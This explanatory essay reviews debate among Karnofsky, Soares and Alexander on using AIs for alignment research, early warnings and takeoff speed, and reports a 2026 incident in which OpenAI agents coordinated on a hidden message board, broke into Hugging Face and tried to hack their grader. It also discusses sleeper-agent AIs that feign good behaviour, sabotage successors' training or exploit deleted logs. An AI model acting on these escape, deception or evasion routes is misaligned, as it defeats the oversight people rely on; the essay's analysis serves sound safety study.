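Karnofsky proposed observations that should change each person's mind. He said Soares should update if AIs trained with roughly the methods of early 2023 did really useful alignment research while humanity was still around, and while at least some of those AIs still seemed silly in important ways or showed little sign of reflecting on their goals. To set a standard for useful research, Karnofsky listed a number of recent alignment papers and posts. An AI, or an identifiable group of AIs, should be the top contributor to something about as impressive as the 20th percentile of that list. The work should show a real attempt to wrestle with the problem, and should not look like the product of a weird trick.

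Karnofsky, in turn, should revise his view if AIs were quite often lead authors on work as interesting as an average paper in *Science* or *Nature*, but nothing comparable had appeared in alignment. Soares broadly accepted this test but doubted that the result would be clear, because he considers a lot of well-regarded alignment work hopeless, and both men would feel vindicated if they judged the same papers differently.

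AIs have already done impressive alignment research, though on narrow problems. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 working on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model teaches a stronger one, as a small-scale stand-in for humans supervising AI smarter than themselves. A score of 0 means the strong model ends up no better than its teacher, and 1 means it reaches its full potential. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days by refining existing methods. The AIs reached 0.97 after five more days, for about $18,000. Their best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, but it produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system.

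Chen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents the broader task of reducing ten known failures in small models, including deception, flattery and power-seeking. The best methods also worked on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For seven of the failures, 28 experienced safety researchers each spent up to eight hours devising a method, and the best AI method beat the best human one on all seven. The comparison favored the AIs, which could test and revise about 150 methods while the humans got one attempt. Still, giving the AIs a human idea to start from did not improve their results.

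One experiment in the study looks like a small version of Karnofsky's plan. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had received some but not most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the model scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the fully trained version that Anthropic released. Sonnet 5 used only about 2,400 examples. The audit covered the same ten failures that Sonnet 5 was trying to fix, so the result is only weak evidence about failures that nobody had thought to measure.

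So some of Karnofsky's conditions are met. AIs do useful alignment research, and neither study reports an AI revising its goals or seeking power. In Chen and colleagues' main experiments, however, monitors caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same method in the hope of scoring higher by chance.

It is much less clear that the work reaches the required standard. In both studies, humans chose the problems and the measures of success, and the AIs found ways to raise the scores. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, separates such experiments from conceptual research, which asks what alignment should mean and how to measure it. He thinks experimental work is the most obvious fit for current AI, and he counts designing benchmarks as closer to conceptual work. Consistent with this, *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) found that humans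 still play a pivotal role in creating benchmarks, particularly in coming up with ideas. Conceptual research is also closer to what Soares meant by research that moves the needle.

Soares could also argue that training no longer resembles the methods of early 2023, because reinforcement learning now plays a larger role. Karnofsky's half of the test depends on the same judgement about quality. He should change his view if the alignment work falls short of his standard while AIs regularly lead good research in other sciences. The evidence so far favours Karnofsky on research with a clear measure of success, but it doesn't settle the rest of the disagreement.

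### Telling a real solution from a convincing one

Even if AIs produce an alignment method in time, humans have to know whether it works. Alexander compares such a method to calculus, which took Newton to invent but many students can check and use. A pessimistic friend of his pointed out that Newton's theory of gravity also seemed correct, until Einstein noticed it was subtly wrong. If the AI is a sleeper agent, it might deliberately supply an answer that is convincing, easy to use and wrong.

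Soares thinks institutions would fail at this even without such an AI. He imagines one company telling regulators that its model rarely says bad words, another saying that tests show its model can't yet deceive people, and a third saying that its AIs will solve alignment. He doesn't think officials could choose between such hunches and promises, though they might be able to choose between well-developed scientific theories of how AI minds work.

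Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute give the most detailed version of the worry in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026). They examine a plan, based partly on Joe Carlsmith's 2025 essay "Can we safely automate alignment research?", in which each generation of AIs helps humans judge whether the next is safe. They argue that the plan could fail even if none of the AIs is scheming, because much of the work consists of judgements that humans make badly, such as how far the results of an experiment on a weak model apply to a stronger one. If developers train AIs to produce research that humans approve of, the remaining mistakes will tend to be the ones that humans miss. Some may be mistakes no human would make, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing to the model being examined that it is in a test.

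Combining the evidence is also difficult. Ten independent papers that each halve the odds that a new AI is scheming would together reduce the probability from 50% to about 0.1%. But if all ten rest on the same assumption, they might together be only slightly stronger evidence than one paper, which would leave the probability at about 33%. These numbers are invented, but Bowkis and colleagues describe the same problem. Researchers in most sciences eventually discover such errors because later experiments fail, but in alignment, people might discover them only after deploying a misaligned AI.

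Carlsmith's essay suggests understanding generalisation from training well enough that people could train AIs on tasks they can check and then trust them on tasks they can't. Another approach is to break hard judgements into easier ones, though Bowkis and colleagues say existing methods for this don't handle linked evidence well. AI reviewers don't yet solve the problem either, since *Aligning Autoresearch* found that current research agents are not good enough at locating cheating.

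Alexander remains hopeful because there may be many routes to alignment, and humans can choose one whose results are easier to check. For instance, if an AI offered a new interpretability method, researchers could try it on many different test models. Parts of Karnofsky's plan also avoid the worst of the difficulty, since engineers can test whether a patch closes a security hole without knowing the goals of the AI that wrote it. The objection is much stronger against a general alignment method for AI far beyond human level, because nobody can safely test such a method first.

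### A few hostile AIs against many safe ones

Even a sound method would not protect against developers who refused to use it. Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, has raised the concern that a few misaligned AIs could defeat many more safe ones. As Karnofsky understood it, the argument assumes that mass destruction is fairly straightforward to cause and that only draconian measures could prevent it.

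Karnofsky answered in a footnote in 2023. He wrote that capable people who want to cause widespread destruction do turn up occasionally, but they have not managed anything of this kind. Individuals have done enormous damage, but by building followings or controlling governments. He also thought hostile AIs would be less likely to attack if they expected to lose. Even after a devastating attack, relatively few surviving humans might be enough to stop them, given that aligned AIs greatly outnumbered the hostile ones. That last point is not very reassuring, since a future in which most people die but AIs don't take over would count as a success by his measure.

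He gave a fuller answer to 80,000 Hours in 2025. Wiblin had suggested that the most reckless company might determine the outcome. Karnofsky replied that when one side has 90% of the resources, it usually wins. He gave the example of criminals, who ignore rules that bind the police, though most places still have reasonably good rule of law. He imagined the leading companies taking moderate precautions, some weaker companies taking fewer, and a few taking none. The leaders' AIs would run most of the economy and help detect and sabotage bad AIs.

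The historical record is reassuring about human attackers, but it includes no attackers that could survive a pandemic unharmed. Wiblin named biological weapons as the strongest case for Byrnes's side, and Karnofsky agreed that they were a theoretical example. Alexander's partial reply is that an AI that killed everyone with a virus would soon lose its electricity, so it would first need robots to run the power plants or new technology to replace industry altogether. He also hopes that friendly AIs would identify a dangerous virus early and have a vaccine ready.

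Wiblin also worried that recklessness could be an advantage, for example if countries felt forced to hand military power to AI before they were comfortable doing so. Karnofsky agreed that this could happen. His answer depends on the more careful companies staying ahead of the less responsible ones. If they don't, he said, "then we do have a problem".

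## Whether early warnings would come and be heeded

Careful companies can't force careless ones to take precautions, but governments can. Karnofsky hopes governments would do so after an early warning, meaning evidence of dangerous AI behaviour that arrives while humans can still act on it.

In the scenario he described in 2023, safe human-level-ish AIs help produce this evidence. They study how dangerous newer systems are, build a demonstration that is hard to dismiss, and help with a campaign to persuade policymakers. Governments then set standards for developers and monitor whether they comply. A country or coalition that is ahead in AI could also use its lead to stop others from building dangerous systems. In Alexander's version, people would see each generation of AI fail without anyone having to build a demonstration. They would then either learn enough fixes to muddle through or become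 frightened enough to slow down.

This part of Karnofsky's argument requires the most from human institutions. He admitted in a footnote that a regime of standards and monitoring built on evidence from early warnings would be a lot more "dignified" than the futures he was defending. If no warnings come, or nobody acts on them, he loses one of his three ways of solving the deployment problem and can only hope for a cheap alignment method or much better computer security.

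### Warnings from inside the model

Researchers might detect a problem inside an AI before it does anything wrong. In *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, Karnofsky distinguished several degrees of success at interpretability. What he called "basic mind-reading" would let researchers tell whether an AI's beliefs contradict its statements, or whether it is pursuing a strange goal nobody intended. More advanced methods would let them trace where an unwanted aim came from, or edit it out. In late 2022 he put the chance of basic mind-reading at about 50/50 if transformative AI, which could dramatically speed up science and technology, was less than a decade away. Given several decades, he expected researchers to get at least that far.

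A basic ability to read an AI's internal states might not fix anything, since an AI trained on those states may learn to disguise them, but it would let developers know when to be more careful.

Interpretability does not yet seem to be a dependable source of warnings. When Anthropic judged in August 2026 that severe and pervasive hidden misalignment was very unlikely, it combined four weaker arguments, which it would hardly have needed to do if it could read its model's aims. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (Karnofsky's brother-in-law), still lists how well developers can look inside a model among the factors that determine whether they lose control of it. The decade in Karnofsky's estimate runs until 2032, so basic mind-reading could still arrive in time. But the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research,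 according to *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 of their employees.

Even with better tools for examining AIs, people might not heed the warnings. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that signs of deceptive thinking inside an AI were unlikely to convince people if the AI had never behaved badly.

### How much time a warning leaves

A warning is useful only if people have time to understand it and respond. How much time they have depends on the speed of takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. In 2023 Karnofsky saw no reason to put the chance of a jump straight past human level above 50%, but he didn't expect takeoff to be slow. An analysis by the researcher Tom Davidson implied that takeoff might take only months. Karnofsky thought AIs could do a lot of work in that time, but it is very little time for a legislature. In *Policy on the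 AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello.

Much also depends on whether AIs that improve hardware and software during takeoff produce many more AIs of about the same ability or individual AIs that are far more able. Karnofsky thought an explosion in numbers would be easier to manage, though still a serious challenge.

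Soares expects something more abrupt, which he calls the "sharp left turn". He argues that at some point an AI's abilities will start to work far outside the situations it was trained in, but its good behaviour will not carry over. In his view, this is because many kinds of training teach an AI the same lessons about thinking accurately and getting things done, since those lessons are useful whatever the AI wants, while nothing comparable leads it to want what its developers want.

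Soares's main example is human evolution. Natural selection gave our ancestors a taste for food and sex because these spread their genes. When people became clever enough to understand this, they kept enjoying both and invented condoms, rather than adopting gene-spreading as their goal. Humans also overtook other animals without redesigning their own brains, so he does not think an AI would need to rebuild itself to make a similar leap.

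If Soares is right, good results before an AI's abilities take off are very weak evidence that it will stay aligned. He imagines a company that trains its AI to follow instructions, accept shutdown and answer moral questions well, and then concludes that alignment was easy. The results are genuine, but the AI stops accepting shutdown once its abilities take off. Soares expects such results to create a false sense of security. He also expects people who are sceptical now to stay sceptical until it is too late, because he thinks most of the evidence that could have warned them has already arrived.

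He concedes that this feature of his view is inconvenient, since it leaves little that could prove him wrong in time. A better theory of intelligence might change his mind, or seeing AI pass certain thresholds of ability without a sharp left turn, but he could not say in advance what those thresholds were.

By 2025 Karnofsky thought the evidence favoured a more gradual path. A chart that appeared in the blog *Wait But Why* and in a talk by the philosopher Nick Bostrom puts a bird, a chimp, a "village idiot" and Einstein close together on a scale of intelligence, which suggests that AI will pass quickly through the human range. Karnofsky, speaking to 80,000 Hours, called the chart "falsified". He estimated that AI reached bird level no earlier than GPT-2, in about 2019, and had passed the village idiot by GPT-4 in 2023. Researchers had since had two and a half years with AIs that were capable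 enough to be worth studying but too weak to hide everything or take over.

Nearly four years have passed since GPT-4, almost as long as AI took to get from bird to village idiot by Karnofsky's dating. If the chart were right, the period since GPT-4 should have been far shorter. The models of this period have also been worth studying. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei calls the current ones a gold mine of insight into how AI can go wrong. He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because studying the models of that time was like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology.

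In the same essay, Amodei writes that AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI is increasingly able to help build its successors. Wiblin had told Karnofsky a year earlier that the most troubling scenarios were those in which progress sped up again after a slower stretch. So the chart could be roughly right about the next year even if it was wrong about the last four. Four years without a sharp left turn are slight evidence against Soares's view, but he never said when it would come.

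### An AI that waits

Even a slow takeoff gives no warning if the dangerous AIs behave well throughout. In *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)*, Alexander imagines an AI trained to make cake that would prefer to make an odd crystal of sugar and fat. The AI knows that humans would retrain it if it started making crystals, so it makes cake and waits for an opportunity. He compares it to an American who secretly supports the Soviet Union and is clever enough to spend years getting into the CIA rather than foolishly announce his views in the town square.

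Humans make poor sleeper agents because few can bear to spend years pretending, but an AI might manage it. Developers would then fix the faults that make an AI too stupid to hide its failures, but miss the ones that make it a good sleeper agent. On this view, people hoping for a failure alarming enough to change policy will "wait in vain".

When Karnofsky considered how a hostile AI might prepare for a takeover, he started from the idea that its best strategy could be to do nothing. It would be helpful and honest, and people would put it in charge of more and more until it was writing everyone's code. He said this leaves people who worry about alignment in "an almost impossible position". For the same reason, he thinks releasing a biological weapon would be one of the worst moves such an AI could make, because it would alert and enrage everyone without giving the AI control of the world.

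Waiting is risky for the AI, though. Wiblin pointed out that a newer model with different goals might replace it. Karnofsky agreed, and thought this could push the AI to secretly interfere with the training of its successors so that they would resemble it or cooperate with it. Humans would then know to look for such interference. Progress in alignment research would add to the pressure to act, because the AI would have less time before somebody exposed it or built a better-behaved replacement.

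He also doubts that every AI would be so calculating, and expects that some might cause trouble even when doing so was stupid. An AI that never attempts a takeover in training also never earns a reward for one, so its desire to take over might fade.

Alexander replies that a revolt by millions of AIs would take a lot of discussion, which humans could notice, much as the FBI usually intercepts human plotters. He adds that the AIs might not even want to join forces. The cake-making AI could instead offer to show humans what had gone wrong with its motives in return for a million dollars to spend on sugar crystals. Yudkowsky worries that superintelligent AIs could make binding commitments to one another without explicit communication. Alexander accepts that this would be a very bad sign, but he expects AIs to become good at alignment research first.

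These replies are strongest for AIs of roughly human ability, the AIs Karnofsky's argument needs them to cover. They give reasons to expect that some hostile AIs would slip up. But an absence of warning signs would still not be reassuring, because a hostile AI that is waiting to act looks the same from outside as a well-behaved one.

A disaster might also happen without anyone realising that an AI was responsible. Many business customers use AI under agreements that require every interaction to be deleted, so investigators might have no record of what the AI did. If the AI had used an employee's login details, investigators might blame the employee. An AI trying to cause harm could even choose such a customer for this reason. Karnofsky compares the result to the argument over whether COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory, where uncertainty about the cause makes it harder to respond. He suggests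 compromises, such as keeping records securely for a limited time or giving customers extra usage if they agree to share some data. He thinks people who want strict regulation should care about this more than they do, since they are probably relying on some shocking event to create the political will.

### What people did with the warnings up to 2025

Alexander was "not too optimistic" about what would happen if people caught a few sleeper agents. He thought they might decide that one cake-making robot had gone mad in one strange situation and that all the others were fine. He took some comfort from how alarmed people became in 2023 about fairly mild misbehaviour by Microsoft's Bing chatbot. He also concluded from the pandemic that people never react appropriately, but can switch very quickly from underreacting to overreacting.

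For a while, Karnofsky saw concern about AI spread beyond alarm about a chatbot. In 2023 the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton said publicly that they were worried, and both joined the heads of the top AI companies in signing a statement on the risk of extinction. The British government held an international summit that made such worries more respectable.

The mood had changed by the time he wrote "Less Dignity, More Hope", a private memo he circulated around the start of 2025. He told 80,000 Hours that even moderate attempts to regulate AI had met with "incredible hostility". Some American politicians had tried to stop states from regulating AI, even though they had put no federal rules in place. When Grok called itself MechaHitler, its developer seemed to suffer few consequences. He thought few people would dispute this "less dignity" half of the memo. The hopeful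 half was more controversial. It rested mostly on AI's slow passage through the range of human ability, and partly on the short, narrow tasks that companies were using in training.

### The Hugging Face hack

A much more serious warning came in July 2026. Between the 8th and the 20th, AI agents running inside OpenAI broke out of the company's systems and into those of other organisations, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Leech and Fraser's *Two Reports on the OpenAI-Hugging Face Attack* (2026). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents had coordinated the hack over several days on an unauthorised message board.

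OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents in that period. They started out independent, but 1,196 of them found the board and more than 700 used it to discuss cheating. They were working on a hacking benchmark that they could not fully solve legitimately. Amodei writes that they attacked targets unrelated to their task, tried to hack the system that graded them, and sacrificed themselves for the group.

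Alexander had hoped humans would overhear AIs making plans together. These agents wrote to each other in English, or something close to it, on OpenAI's own infrastructure, but Leech and Fraser say agents had been using the board since May and the company repeatedly failed to detect this. The hack also makes an explosion in the number of AIs look less manageable than Karnofsky suggested. He had told 80,000 Hours that AIs attempting a takeover might struggle to coordinate, especially across different companies, but these agents did coordinate within a single company.

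In other ways this was the kind of warning he had hoped for. The agents were too impatient to be good sleeper agents, nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei thinks a more capable group with similar motives could have been catastrophic. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers, causing perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Although he runs OpenAI's main rival, he said every leading company should act as if the hack had happened to it, and that less severe incidents had occurred elsewhere, including the ones at Anthropic.

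### How governments and companies responded

The European Union already had a law, the AI Act, and its AI Office gained powers to enforce it in August 2026. By mid-October the office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about their security, outside evaluation and monitoring. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, says the office found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient. It is not certain that the law applies, and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about its reach. Early in December the European Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. Formal investigations could open that month and could lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

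Companies have responded too. Yudkowsky had predicted that a project that found its AI planning to deceive people would carry on. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training in 2026, although Anthropic has since resumed most of what it stopped. In September, Amodei said that companies must slow down and gave two reasons, the Hugging Face hack and the recent acceleration. At the end of November, he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve its security and alignment. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities to alignment and related projects, as Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

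It is hard to say whether the delay counts as heeding a warning. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no incident prompted it, but two months earlier he had cited an incident as a reason to slow down in general.

The delay may also achieve little. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The effect is small partly because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

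He is more positive about another of Anthropic's measures. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for capabilities research. Lifland's group estimates that if developers kept this up throughout takeoff, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Amodei has proposed a legal minimum of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which the group thinks would delay it by about two months.

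Gould and Bostock (2026) found in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, a later milestone, by 37 days. The delay is small because researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. These figures aren't an independent check on Lifland's, since both come from models built by the AI Futures Project.

All of these measures fall short of Amodei's own standard. In September he wrote that an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the 14-day wait to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. Because America's lead over China is much shorter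 than that, he concludes that such a slowdown would probably require an international agreement. Amodei responds to such proposals by arguing that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

The US Congress has not yet passed a law to regulate the most advanced AI. Amodei has proposed principles for one, under which companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and to disclose serious incidents publicly. The government could block a model's release, or even its training, if it posed an unacceptable risk to the public. Lifland, who quotes these proposals, supports them, but he expects disputes over what to block because the science of risk assessment is too undeveloped to settle them. If takeoff lasts only a few months, legislators would need to have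 such a system working before takeoff starts.
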